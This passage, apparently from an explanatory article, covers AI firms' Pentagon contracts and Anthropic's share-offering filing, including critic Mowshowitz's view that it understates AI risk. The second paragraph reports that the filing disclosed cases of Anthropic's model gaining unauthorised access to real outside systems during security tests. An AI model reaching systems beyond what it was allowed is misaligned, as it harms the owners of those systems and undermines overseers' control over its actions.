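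The Intercept later sued for records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described the relationship as intimate. The same month, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had done military work like its competitors, although its public quarrel with the Pentagon had made it look very different from them.

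Anthropic's share-offering filing is a better source on safety than most company announcements, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Nolan reported that Anthropic disclosed cases in which its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. For the first half of the year, that share would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion.

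Mowshowitz still thought the filing played down the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to give up money for safety. He noted that Anthropic would slow the development of more capable models only as part of an industry-wide effort. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to sound like a normal business, but Anthropic did tell investors that some employees had joined because of its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to it.
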